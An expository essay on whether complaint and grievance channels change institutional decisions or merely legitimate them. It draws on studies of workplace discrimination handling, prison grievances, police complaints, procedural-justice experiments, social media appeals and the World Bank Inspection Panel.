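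American courts have two main tests for discrimination. Disparate treatment means that an employer treated someone worse because of a trait such as her sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule, such as a minimum height, excludes far more women than men and the business doesn't need it. All the handlers said they used neither test. Instead, they asked more loosely whether managers had treated the employee fairly. This probably makes it harder to challenge a rule, because an employer can apply a height requirement fairly to every applicant and still exclude most women.

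The handlers often concluded that the problem was something other than discrimination. One looked into a claim of sexual harassment, decided that the man "was putting down everybody", and brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. Another found that managers had failed to accommodate a disabled employee because they had given everyone in the area poor assignments. This handler looked beyond the individual, but the discrimination claim still disappeared. *Internal Dispute Resolution*, the study's 1993 article, describes handlers recasting discrimination claims as "typical managerial problems".

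The remedies were personal too. None of the employers paid money. One settled about three quarters of its cases with an apology, and several moved people so that their "paths don't cross". Eight of the ten kept complaints confidential. One company fired a man for sexual harassment but, citing his right to privacy, told his coworkers only that he no longer worked there. As a result, the next woman with a similar complaint could not point to his case. Edelman and colleagues conclude that each employee has to renegotiate what discrimination means.

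Edelman and colleagues also give the handlers considerable credit. Six of the ten said they usually finished a case within two weeks, and they often helped people who would have lost in court. Employees won only 21 percent of federal job discrimination cases between 1978 and 1985. The interviews are limited evidence because the sample was small and not random, and the researchers had no independent way to check how many of the "personality clashes" were really discrimination.

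### When judges accept the procedure as proof

An employee who gets nowhere inside the company can still sue, and a judge can examine the employer's rules. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who led the interview study, later argued that internal procedures had weakened this safeguard too. She made the argument in *Working Law* (2016), which Dobbin reviews in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*. Congress had banned discrimination without specifying what employers must do. Employers responded with policies, training and grievance procedures that looked like compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance. Company lawyers cited the procedures in court, judges gradually accepted them as evidence of good faith, and in 1998 the Supreme Court approved grievance procedures as a defense in certain harassment cases.

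Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested part of this account on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted how often a judge treated an employer's policy or procedure as a sign of nondiscrimination without seriously asking whether it worked. By the late 1990s, judges did this in about a third of opinions. In one later case, an employer required employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, and the plaintiff's supervisor was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but observed that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

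For each policy or procedure that a judge accepted in this way, the odds that the employee won anything were about two thirds lower, after controlling for the type of case and other factors. The drop was nearly as large as when the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate. Krieger and colleagues cannot tell whether the procedures swayed judges or whether judges cited them to justify a decision they had already made. Grievance procedures were also only one of 45 kinds of policy and practice in the study, so the result does not isolate their effect. But it suggests that a complaint channel can help protect a rule from scrutiny both inside and outside the company.

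### What followed when employers adopted grievance procedures

The effect of harassment procedures on harassment is hard to measure, because a good procedure may bring in more complaints. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, used women's share of management jobs as an indirect measure. Harassed women often quit, so a programme that reduces harassment should leave more women in management. They followed 805 American employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared that share before and after each employer adopted a procedure, adjusting for other policies and for changes in the workforce.

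On average, the share of Asian-American women in management fell after employers adopted grievance procedures. Changes for white, Black and Hispanic women were too small to distinguish from chance. Where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women all fell, but where women held more than 37.5 percent, the share of Hispanic women rose.

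Dobbin and Kalev think retaliation explains the declines, citing a survey of federal workers in which 66 percent of women who filed complaints faced it. A procedure that depends on a named victim makes that victim easy to punish. By contrast, the share of women managers rose, by as much as 16 percent in some workplaces, after managers were trained to recognize harassment and step in. This training addresses behavior across the workplace without requiring anyone to file a complaint first.

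The study was not an experiment, however. Employers may have adopted procedures because harassment was already driving women out, and women can leave management for many other reasons.

In November 2018 the United States Postal Service moved discrimination complaints from phone and mail to a mainly online system, which made complaining easier where people had good internet access. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* (Narayan, 2024) compared counties with more and less broadband before and after the change. Complaints that included a sex-based allegation rose by about 40 percent, but the gaps between men and women in turnover, hiring and promotion did not change. The study therefore found no sign of the backlash that Dobbin and Kalev describe, or of any improvement. The Postal Service is heavily unionized and regulated, so women there may be safer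 from retaliation than in the private companies. Narayan also studied greater use of an existing procedure, which may have different effects from introducing a new one.

### Grievances in California prisons

Prisoners depend on a single institution for food, medicine and safety, so a prison rule can harm thousands of people at once. In California they complain on a form known as a 602. According to *It Depends on the Outcome* (Jenness and Calavita 2018), a prisoner has 15 days from the incident to file, and one paragraph plus an optional extra page to explain the problem and propose a remedy. The grievance can pass through three levels of review, all run by the corrections department. Of the 15,836 grievances that reached the third level in 2005–2006, the department fully granted 0.2 percent, or about 32. Jenness and Calavita estimate that it fully granted roughly 2 percent at each of the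 lower levels.

They interviewed 23 officials and 120 randomly chosen men held in three prisons, and analyzed 459 written grievances. According to their project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, prisoners wrote mostly about their legal rights and daily needs, while officials answered mostly in terms of bureaucratic requirements and procedure. Officials did so even more as an appeal neared the final level.

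In 2006 a prisoner in a desert prison complained of temperatures of 114 degrees Fahrenheit in overcrowded concrete cells, and pointed out that even the prison's dog kennels had air conditioning. Calavita and Jenness use his grievance in *Inside the Pyramid of Disputes* (2013) to illustrate the conditions prisoners contested. Everyone in those cells would have suffered from the heat, but the department received the complaint as one man's appeal.

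The most common subject of grievances was medical care, at 21 percent. In 2011, in *Brown v. Plata*, the US Supreme Court held that medical and mental health care in California's prisons was so poor that it violated the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and it upheld an order that the state reduce its prison population. The decision came from class actions, lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Prisoners had been reporting bad medical care on 602 forms for years, but those forms could not lead to a ruling about crowding across the whole system.

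Prisoners rarely filed grievances about some problems. In the interviews, 39 percent of prisoners named disrespect by staff as a problem, but only 9 percent of grievances alleged staff misconduct. Calavita and Jenness suggest that fear is part of the reason, since prisoners often told them that complaining about staff was especially likely to bring reprisals.

### Filing complaints away

The scholar Sara Ahmed found similar fears in universities. Ahmed resigned from Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2016 over its failure to address sexual harassment. For *Complaint!* (2021), she interviewed about 40 students and staff who had made or considered making complaints about harassment, bullying or discrimination. Many described procedures that existed on paper but led nowhere, and one spoke of a "complaint graveyard". Many also described colleagues who came to treat the complainant as the problem.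 Because complaints were confidential, a student might never learn that others had complained about the same professor.

Ahmed's interviews explain why people give up and how a university can hold several complaints about one person without connecting them. They cannot show how often either happens, because people who had been treated well had less reason to volunteer for an interview. She encourages complainants to find each other so that they are less isolated, and her book includes a chapter by former Goldsmiths students who worked on their complaints together.

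### What a pile of complaints can reveal

Defenders of complaint channels can reply that complaint files contain plenty of evidence about faulty rules. In the heating example, an official who sorted the 600 successful complaints by cause would quickly notice how many involved marriage certificates. The ministry could then find the faulty rule without a random sample, though it would still need one to estimate how many people the rule had harmed.

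In *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2019), the legal scholars Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach used about 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers to predict which officers would later cost the city money in civil rights lawsuits. Investigators had upheld very few of the allegations. Even so, the 1 percent of officers with the worst complaint records generated almost five times as many payouts as the average officer. Complaints that fail for lack of proof can therefore still be informative when they are counted together.

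But if 1 percent of officers generate five times the average number of payouts, they account for only about 5 percent of all payouts. Complaint records are also more likely to name the officer than the policy the officer was following. If commanders order everyone to stop young men in certain neighborhoods, the complaints will be spread across many officers, and ranking officers by complaints could fail to reveal the order. Analysts would have to sort the complaints by place, type of stop or policy to find it.

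The records also leave out people who never complain. For years, Illinois law generally required anyone complaining about a police officer to sign a sworn statement before a full investigation could begin. In *Going the Extra Mile* (2018), the economist Bocar Ba found that Chicagoans were less likely to sign the farther they had to travel to the office that took the statements. A neighborhood far from the office could therefore appear to have fewer problems with the police than it did. Banwell-Moore and Tomczak conclude in *Complaints* (2023) that the obstacles to complaining in prisons in England and Wales, which include fear, bureaucracy and the pressure to hide emotion, affect some groups of prisoners more than others.

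Several changes to ordinary channels would make patterns easier to find. In a guide for employers, Dobbin and Kalev write that confidentiality often stops investigators from looking for a pattern, because asking around would reveal who the accused is. They describe an escrow system in which a victim records a dated complaint, keeps it sealed, and learns if somebody else reports the same person. Another system gives employers complaint totals by department. In *Towards Effective and Inclusive Grievance Redress Mechanisms in Education*, Pande (2022) urges governments to publish the number and nature of complaints and how many they resolve, so that outsiders can spot systematic failures. Pande's review of more than 200 works found that efforts of this kind have mostly focused on local government and have not yet influenced high-level policy.

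### Group complaints and inquiries without a complainant

A channel can also accept a complaint about the rule itself. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, takes complaints from groups of two or more people. England and Wales went further in 2018 with the police "super-complaint", which lets approved organizations complain, without naming a victim, about a pattern in policing that harms the public.

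In the first one, Liberty and Southall Black Sisters, two rights organizations, complained that police were passing victims' details to immigration authorities, which made migrant women afraid to report violence. A woman who filed an ordinary complaint about this would have drawn attention to her own immigration status. In 2020 the police inspectorate and two other bodies recommended that police stop sharing domestic abuse victims' details when they only had doubts about the victim's immigration status. They also asked the Home Office, the ministry responsible for both policing and immigration, to review the policy. The Home Office did so, and in 2021 rejected a general ban on sharing. The group complaint got the rule itself reviewed, but the ministry still decided whether to change it.

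Some bodies can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Under the EU treaties, the European Ombudsman can open inquiries on its own initiative, and the US Justice Department can investigate a police force for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. An investigator with this power can choose which rule to examine, request the files of people who never complained, and make recommendations that apply to everyone. Such an investigator is the closest real equivalent to the reviewer in the heating example.

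The Justice Department used this power in Chicago in December 2015, after the city released a video of an officer shooting the teenager Laquan McDonald. Chicago had received more than 30,000 complaints of police misconduct in the previous five years and had upheld fewer than 2 percent. In January 2017 the department reported that officers routinely used unreasonable force, and traced this partly to poor training and a failure to hold officers accountable. The report did not bind the city, and the new administration in Washington declined to pursue a court order, so the Illinois attorney general sued. In 2019 a federal judge approved a settlement that required Chicago to change its policies on force, training and discipline.

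## Whether being heard makes people accept power that has not changed

Chicago changed its rules under a court-approved settlement, but most complaints change neither the rule nor the decision. Critics think even these complaints help the institution. According to premise 3, the families in the valley come to think better of the bank because someone at the complaint office listened to them, even though the dam opens on schedule.

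Research on this began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes. They distinguished process control, a say in the evidence and arguments that a decision-maker hears, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. The bank's complaint office gives the families some process control but no decision control. Thibaut and Walker found that process control makes a procedure seem fairer, which was the first systematic evidence for the voice effect. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews a literature of hundreds of studies, which found similar effects across many countries in courts, workplaces and encounters with the police.

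People will even put up with delay to get a hearing. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to save court time by sending smaller car accident lawsuits to an informal hearing before an arbitrator, whose decision either side could reject. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that cases took longer than before. Few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, but many people who would have settled privately now chose the hearing, and private settlements fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. In surveys, both sides rated telling their story more important than winning or saving money.

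In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 studies and found that a fair procedure typically affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad than when it was good, so a hearing seems most useful to an institution when it intends to reject a complaint.

### A hearing after the decision

We cannot tell from most of these studies whether people valued the hearing itself or the influence they hoped it would give them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. The experimenter decided how many schedules the 180 male undergraduates had to draw up. The experiment crossed three kinds of voice with three kinds of information about the task (relevant, irrelevant or none).

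| Group | What the experimenter did | Final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Heard beforehand | Proposed 12 schedules, asked for the students' views, then announced a lower goal | 10 |
| Heard afterwards | Announced the goal, told the students it would not change, asked for their views, then repeated the goal | 10 |
| Not heard | Announced the goal | 10 |

The students who spoke after the decision knew that nothing they said would lower the goal, but they still judged the procedure fairer than the students who had no say did. They also felt they had more control, averaging 2.52 on a five-point scale against 1.68. Both groups worked to the same goal, so a better result cannot explain the differences.

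The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but they also saw the goal fall from 12 to 10 after they had spoken, so they received a concession as well as a hearing. Their ratings therefore don't show how people react when an institution listens and then does what it had already planned, which is what critics suspect complaint channels of doing.

It is also odd that students felt more control over a goal they had been told was fixed. Some may not have believed the experimenter. In Lind and colleagues' analysis, feelings of control accounted for only part of the voice effect. The stakes were also far lower than for a family in the valley that loses its field, since a student who disliked the goal lost only a few minutes.

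### Hope of influence or a sign of standing

Thibaut and Walker thought people value a hearing because it might get them a better result. Allan Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler later argued that people also take a polite hearing as a sign that the authority sees them as full members of a group they care about, and a refusal to listen as a sign that it sees them as outsiders.

If people value being heard because they hope to influence decisions, a complaint channel that never gives them anything should lose its appeal as they find this out. If they value it as a sign of their standing, courteous staff could keep complainants fairly content for years while conceding little, provided that the complainants want to belong.

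In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (2014), Hildreth, Moore and Blader tested these explanations against each other. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box, and promised five dollars to the half with the most creative lists. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The rest learned that participants normally got this chance, but that they would write about their hometowns instead.

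Half of the students had to lose, but before anyone knew the result, those who had explained their ideas were more confident of winning. They also judged the procedure fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale compared with 6.48. Students' confidence was almost unrelated to how fair they found the procedure, so it did not explain the voice effect.

A second experiment, with 355 people, added questions about whether participants felt valued and respected, and a group who wrote about their hometowns without learning that someone else might get to explain. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people who had a say, 6.28 among those who did not know they might have had one, and 6.09 among those the experimenter openly refused. Feeling valued statistically accounted for much of the gap between people who had a say and those the experimenter refused, but it did not explain the gap between people who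 had a say and those who did not know about the possibility.

This moderately supports the idea of standing. Participants rated fairness and feeling valued in the same questionnaire, so someone in a bad mood might have marked down both. The effects were also small. After people learned whether they had won, the result affected their feelings about the session and the experimenter more than voice did. Still, the experiment suggests that an institution loses little by not offering a complaint office to people who never expected one. It probably loses more by closing an office that people know about, or by excluding them from one that everyone else can use.

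Lind and the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos have proposed another explanation, called fairness heuristic theory. People who depend on an authority want to know whether they can trust it but often can't find out directly, so they judge it by what they can see, such as whether it let them speak. In laboratory experiments, voice mattered less when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy or what other people had received. On this account, a complaint office would impress newcomers more than people who have dealt with the institution for twenty years.

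### What people do after a fair hearing

Rating a procedure as fair takes little effort. An institution benefits more if perceived fairness also changes how people act, and there is some evidence that it does. MacCoun describes a study of federal arbitration by Lind and others, in which litigants could accept an award or go on to trial. Their view of the procedure's fairness predicted their choice better than the size of the award did.

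Another study that Lind led followed 996 American workers who had lost their jobs. The best predictor of whether they sued was how their employer had treated them during the dismissal, ahead of how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal. The workers would still have lost their jobs, so this effect is close to what critics mean by legitimation. It also supports premise 1, since lawsuits are a form of opposition. The study was not an experiment, but follow-up interviews suggested that the treatment influenced the decision to sue rather than the reverse.

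The effect on compliance looks weaker. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in officials (coefficient 0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted whether people accepted a decision far better than a fair outcome did (0.09). All three predicted compliance only weakly, with coefficients of 0.12 or below. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear, which can also make people comply, whatever they think of the procedure.

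Surveys like this one also leave open whether trust or perceived fairness came first. The political scientist James Gibson objected in 1989 that people who already trust an authority may see its procedures as fair for that reason. MacCoun concludes that trust and perceived fairness almost certainly influence each other. If so, people will judge the same hearing less fair when they distrust the institution that holds it.

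Field experiments with police have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at some roadside breath tests followed a script that invited drivers' views and explained the reasons for the test (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). Drivers at these tests thought better of the police than drivers at ordinary tests. When MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers came away less satisfied. In three American cities, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned high-crime areas to officers with or without intensive training in fair treatment. Trained officers behaved more respectfully, and residents of their areas were less likely to think that police harassed people, but residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not clearly improve.

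These encounters were mostly brief, and none of the trials tested a complaint office. But the trials suggest that a policy of listening has less predictable effects in the field than a hearing has in a laboratory, perhaps because people bring earlier experiences to the encounter.

### False consciousness

A colleague of MacCoun once watched lawyers and a judge work out a settlement in an injury case. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

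Critics see this as manipulation. In a 1952 essay, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how con artists "cool the mark out", calming victims so that they accept the loss and go home quietly. He thought shops' complaint departments did something similar. Later critics connected such practices with the Marxist idea of false consciousness. *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (Fox, 1999) uses the psychologist John Jost's definition of false consciousness as holding false beliefs that go against one's own interests and help to keep one at a disadvantage.

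Fox argues that attention to procedure encourages such beliefs. A procedure may look fair without being fair, or it may be fair while the law it applies determines the outcome in advance. Fox also blames researchers, who found that people care a great deal about procedure. Some then advised authorities to shift public attention from results to methods. A complaint office that followed this advice would teach its staff to be courteous and leave the resettlement policy unchanged.

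One objection is that it is patronizing to claim that complainants don't understand their own situation, and that a scholar who claims this can dismiss anyone who disagrees. Fox accepts that scholars can misuse the idea this way, and that it can obscure how often people have resisted domination. He still thinks the idea is useful, because psychologists routinely help individuals give up mistaken beliefs that harm them.

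MacCoun offers a way to test the charge without deciding what justice requires, by comparing how much influence people think they had with how much they actually had. By this standard, the students who felt more control over a fixed goal probably held a false belief, but the New Jersey litigants who wanted to tell their story, and told it, did not. The woman in the empty courtroom was deceived if she thought her testimony might change the terms, but not if she only wanted a judge to hear what had happened to her.

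Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before people know the outcome, they prefer the procedure that seems most likely to get them what they want, but afterwards they judge it by how well the authority treated them. MacCoun suspects that this shift happens partly because people are making peace with a result they can no longer change, though they may also have learned what they value. Either way, a bank that surveys complainants after closing their cases will probably get more favourable answers than if it had asked them beforehand what kind of procedure they wanted.

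American studies have mostly found that people of different races and incomes give procedure about the same weight, and that members of minorities who feel little attachment to the wider society give it less. If procedure mainly deceived the disadvantaged, one might expect them to give it the most weight. Critics can also make their case without assuming false consciousness. Mergen and Özbilgin describe a legitimation trap that holds people who see through it, because they depend on what the institution controls.

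### When being heard makes people angrier

The psychologist Robert Folger, whose experiments in the 1970s made "voice" a standard term in this research, also described a "frustration effect". People who speak up repeatedly and keep getting a bad result can end up more resentful than people who never had a say. Hildreth and colleagues' finding about hope suggests one reason. If a hearing makes everyone more confident of winning, more people will be disappointed when they lose.

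Folger and several coauthors found in 1979 that people's reactions to an allocation also depend on what their peers think of it. A confidential complaint channel may therefore avoid some frustration, because complainants never hear that others consider the result unfair. The families in the valley would hear this from their neighbors every day.

Frustration also seems to depend on who runs the procedure. Fox cites the psychologist Ronald Cohen, who argued in 1985 that employees often see through participation schemes that their bosses control, whereas people in court rarely become suspicious in this way because judges appear neutral. This fits Luhmann's view that decision-makers have to present themselves as independent. A complaint office whose staff report to the bank's managers is closer to the employees' scheme than to a court, so results from arbitration and trials probably overstate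 how well it would pacify people.

The effect of being heard can also depend on how confident the leader is. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which a leader heard people either before or after deciding. Those heard afterwards felt more negative and were more willing to withdraw, but only if the leader was confident. Perhaps people doubted that a hesitant leader's decision was final. A large bank is unlikely to seem hesitant when it announces that construction will begin in May, so the result for confident leaders may apply to it.

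Procedure also matters less to people who are sure of the right answer. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague, participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. A farmer who has worked the same riverbank for thirty years may be just as certain that the bank owes her money. But MacCoun points out that people in lawsuits are usually convinced they are right and still respond to how the court treats them. It is unclear why the two situations differ.

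### Appeals on social media

Social media companies decide millions of cases, which makes it easier to test different procedures. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about whether a controversial post should stay up. They randomly varied the decision and who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a jury of users, or a panel of experts modelled on bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board. Participants then answered five questions about the legitimacy of the process, and their combined score had a range of 20 points.

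Experts scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Agreement with the decision mattered far more. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who agreed most with a decision than among those who disagreed most. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision, so some of this effect is built into the score, but answers to the other questions followed a similar pattern.

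The participants judged other people's posts and had no hearing themselves, so the experiment does not test the voice effect. It does suggest that changing who makes an institution's decisions is not enough to win over people who dislike them. Few participants cared much about independence either. Of those who considered the expert panel the most impartial process, only 8 percent gave its independence from the company as a reason.

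Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment for *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), comparing several ways of contesting an automated moderation decision with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. This is the clearest evidence here against premise 3, because the appeals didn't produce the legitimacy that critics expect. People may get little sense of standing from typing into a box when they have no idea who will read it. In later design sessions, described in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), users asked for representation, better communication and more compassion.

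Recent studies suggest that it is easy to make people feel they have a voice, but that the feeling may not last. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, had 2,936 Americans report a post through one of 54 randomly assigned versions of a reporting form. Adding a text box for comments made people feel they had more of a say, and showing the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent. But participants rated the form before a moderator had decided anything, so the experiment does not show whether people still feel they have a say after a moderator rejects their report.

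*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) studies people whose posts or accounts Instagram and TikTok had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and who had tried to recover them through the platforms' automated appeals. It finds gaps in these appeals that leave room for discrimination. The study covers only these users, so it cannot measure how satisfied people are with appeals in general. But unlike most participants in experiments, they had something to lose, and the appeals did not make them accept the platforms' power.

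### People whom the authority does not count as members

If voice works by showing people that they belong, it should work less well on people who don't belong to the authority's group, or don't want to. Several of the studies that MacCoun reviews support this. One, a 1998 study by Heather Smith, Tyler and others, found that how an authority treated people mattered more to them when the authority came from their own group. Tyler and Lind found something similar in conflicts at work, including among Japanese and Western teachers of English in Japan. People cared more about fair treatment when the conflict was within their group, and more about getting a good outcome when it was with another group.

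Huo and others surveyed union members of different ethnicities about conflicts with their supervisors. Most were more willing to accept a supervisor's decision if they thought the procedure was fair. The exception was people who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. They were rare in the United States, where most minority members also identified as Americans. Such people would probably be much more common in the valley, where few have any reason to identify with the bank.

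Outsiders may also be quicker to suspect bias. In an experiment reported in *How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, van den Bos and colleagues, 2006), the experimenter let another participant give an opinion but refused to let the subject do so. Subjects reacted most negatively when both the experimenter and the other participant belonged to a different group from their own. An institution that gives its own citizens a court but gives foreigners nothing creates a similar situation on a much larger scale.

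People in Afghanistan also judged a foreign authority by a different standard, although the research concerns physical harm rather than hearings. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed men in Pashtun-dominated areas about the NATO-led force and the Taliban. Harm by the foreign force reduced support for it and increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the foreign force. A complaint office run by outsiders would have to overcome this kind of hostility before courtesy could make much difference.

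There are reasons to doubt the prediction, however. Fairness heuristic theory implies the opposite, because people often know little about a foreign institution and so may rely more on how it treats them. A hearing might also make people feel included when they did not before. MacCoun cites a 2004 experiment that does not fit the pattern of stronger reactions to one's own group. Voice effects also differ by culture, and tend to be stronger in countries such as the United States and Germany, where people object more to distant, superior leaders, than in China or Mexico.

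Applying these studies to people under foreign power is also an extrapolation, since union members in California can vote and a Western teacher in Japan can go home. A direct test would offer hearings to randomly chosen villages that a foreign institution governs or harms, hold its decisions constant, and measure whether people there were more willing to accept its authority. On the present evidence, hearings would probably affect these villagers less than they affect citizens, and the villagers would judge the institution more by what it gave them.

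### Citizens, staff and judges

The bank can build the dam without the approval of the valley's residents, so it may care more about persuading its funders, its staff and the judges who rule on its immunity.

The best evidence that onlookers care how others are treated comes from studies of company layoffs by Joel Brockner and others. MacCoun reports that the morale, commitment and cooperation of employees who kept their jobs depended partly on whether managers had explained the layoffs and treated the departing workers with dignity. These employees knew the people who had been laid off and could imagine being next. A taxpayer who helps fund the bank doesn't know the people in the valley and has no reason to imagine being next.

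That taxpayer will also rarely learn how a complaint ended. According to fairness heuristic theory, people rely more on procedure when they don't know the outcome, so having a complaint office might reassure a distant public more than the families, who can see the water rising. The onlookers in Pan and colleagues' study were swayed mainly by whether they agreed with a decision, but they knew what the decision was.

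Other evidence suggests that fair procedures do less to persuade a distant public. In a 1993 experiment, the political scientist Jeffery Mondak told some people that the US Supreme Court followed scrupulous procedures, and found that this did not make them see the court as more legitimate. MacCoun gives the result little weight, because describing a procedure is not the same as changing it. But most citizens only ever get a description of a complaint office abroad. Psychological research on the scope of justice also finds that people do not always apply their standards of fairness to those outside their own group. Citizens who care little about the valley may therefore be comfortable with the dam even without a complaint office.

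Allied governments might value a complaint channel because it helps them defend their cooperation to voters, but the experiments described here did not test this. The evidence about judges is more concrete. Krieger and colleagues found that American judges in discrimination cases accepted employers' procedures without asking whether they worked. A European case shows how a complaint body can help an international organization keep its immunity.

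In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, two men who had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt asked German courts to recognize them as agency employees. The courts refused to hear the claim because the agency had immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this did not violate the men's right to a court. It considered whether they had reasonable alternatives, and pointed to the agency's own appeals board and to possible claims against the firms that had supplied their labor. The men had never used the board, but the judges reasoned that they could and should have, so the board's existence helped protect the agency from their lawsuit.

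## What complaints to the World Bank have changed

A complaint body like the European Space Agency's can help an institution in court even if it never changes a decision. Premise 4 of the critique is the stronger claim that complaints generally leave core decisions unchanged. The World Bank has the longest record for testing this claim, and its complaint procedures closely resemble those in the valley.

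The World Bank Group includes the World Bank, which lends to governments, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies. The Inspection Panel has heard complaints about the Bank's projects since 1994. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), founded in 1999, hears complaints about the IFC and the group's insurance arm.

### How outside pressure created the Inspection Panel

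In the 1980s the Bank financed the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals on India's Narmada River, which meant resettling more than 120,000 people. According to the World Bank's history of the Panel's first 25 years, protests grew until the Bank's president ordered an independent review in 1991. The reviewers reported that the Bank had never obtained a required environmental assessment. An internal task force then found that the Bank rewarded staff for getting as many projects approved as possible.

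Campaigners also took the matter to the US Congress, which had leverage because the United States was the largest contributor to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A subcommittee chaired by Representative Barney Frank heard from people harmed by Bank projects and threatened to withhold the American contribution unless the Bank set up an accountability body. Van Putten (2019) recalls in *It's time to revive the spirit of accountability at the World Bank* that the European Parliament also passed a resolution calling for accountability at the Bank. Van Putten was a member of that parliament and later served on the Panel.

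The Bank's directors approved the Panel in September 1993 but limited its reach. One director warned that individuals would send frivolous complaints, so the directors required at least two complainants. They also dropped the word "independent" from the Panel's formal title at another director's suggestion.

This history does not fit the claim that complaint channels exist only to legitimate power, since the people who fought for the Panel wanted it to restrain the Bank. But the directors agreed to it when they needed to satisfy a funder, so legitimation was one of its purposes from the start. The Panel was also a large concession that outsiders won without any complaint channel.

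### How a case moves

Kolo and Fahrney describe the usual sequence in *The World Bank Inspection Panel Literature Review*. The Panel's three members report to the Bank's board of directors, not its managers.

| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Notify the board and send the complaint to management | Panel |
| Respond to the complaint within 21 days | Management |
| Recommend within another 21 days whether to investigate | Panel |
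| Decide whether there will be an investigation | Board |
| Offer mediation between complainants and the borrowing government (since 2021) | Dispute Resolution Service, a separate office |
| Investigate and report | Panel |
| Write an action plan within six weeks | Management |
| Approve or reject the plan | Board |

Complainants have to show that a Bank project harmed them or probably will, that the harm comes from the Bank's failure to follow its own policies, and that they have already raised the problem with the Bank. The Inspection Panel cannot investigate the borrowing government, even if that government directly caused the harm. It cannot order or recommend a remedy, although after an investigation it probably knows the case better than anyone else at the Bank. Borrowing governments are also represented on the board that decides whether the Panel may investigate.

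The focus on the Bank's own policies can lead to odd results. Bridgeman Fields and Mohr write in *Rethinking Accountability at the World Bank* that the Ethiopian government used Bank funding to evict indigenous people from their land. The Panel acknowledged that the Bank's operations were connected to the displacement and found that the Bank had skipped required assessments, but it did not hold the Bank responsible for the harm.

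### From 186 complaints to remedy

By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, 52 of them from Africa, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, an article by Bradlow and David Hunter. Both are law professors who helped campaign for the Panel. The Panel has received about six complaints a year, while the bank approves hundreds of projects annually. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the harm those projects do, because many people who live near them have never heard of the Panel.

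At registration, the Panel turns away complaints outside its mandate, such as those about how the Bank awards contracts. Only two of the first 15 complaints led to a full investigation, and the board rejected the Panel's recommendation to investigate in four cases. Ibrahim Shihata, then the Bank's chief lawyer, wrote that managers had begun to submit remedial plans before the board voted on whether to investigate. A board member who wanted to protect a borrower could then argue that the plan made an investigation unnecessary.

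In 1999 the board simplified the early stage so that the Panel only had to check whether a complaint was eligible. Over the next decade the board approved all 20 of the Panel's recommendations to investigate. Even so, the Panel has investigated only a minority of the complaints it has received.

Some complaints never reach an investigation because they succeed first. In 1996, 3,000 farmers in Bangladesh sent the Panel handwritten petitions. They farmed islands in the Jamuna River that appeared only in the dry season, and a bridge built with the Bank's money had redirected the current and submerged the islands. The planners had surveyed the river in the rainy season, so they had missed the islands and the roughly 70,000 people who depended on them. While preparing their response, managers and the government drew up a compensation policy, and the Panel decided that an investigation was unnecessary.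 In a table of outcomes this looks like a complaint that the Panel did not pursue, although the farmers won much the same thing as the 80 families in the valley did.

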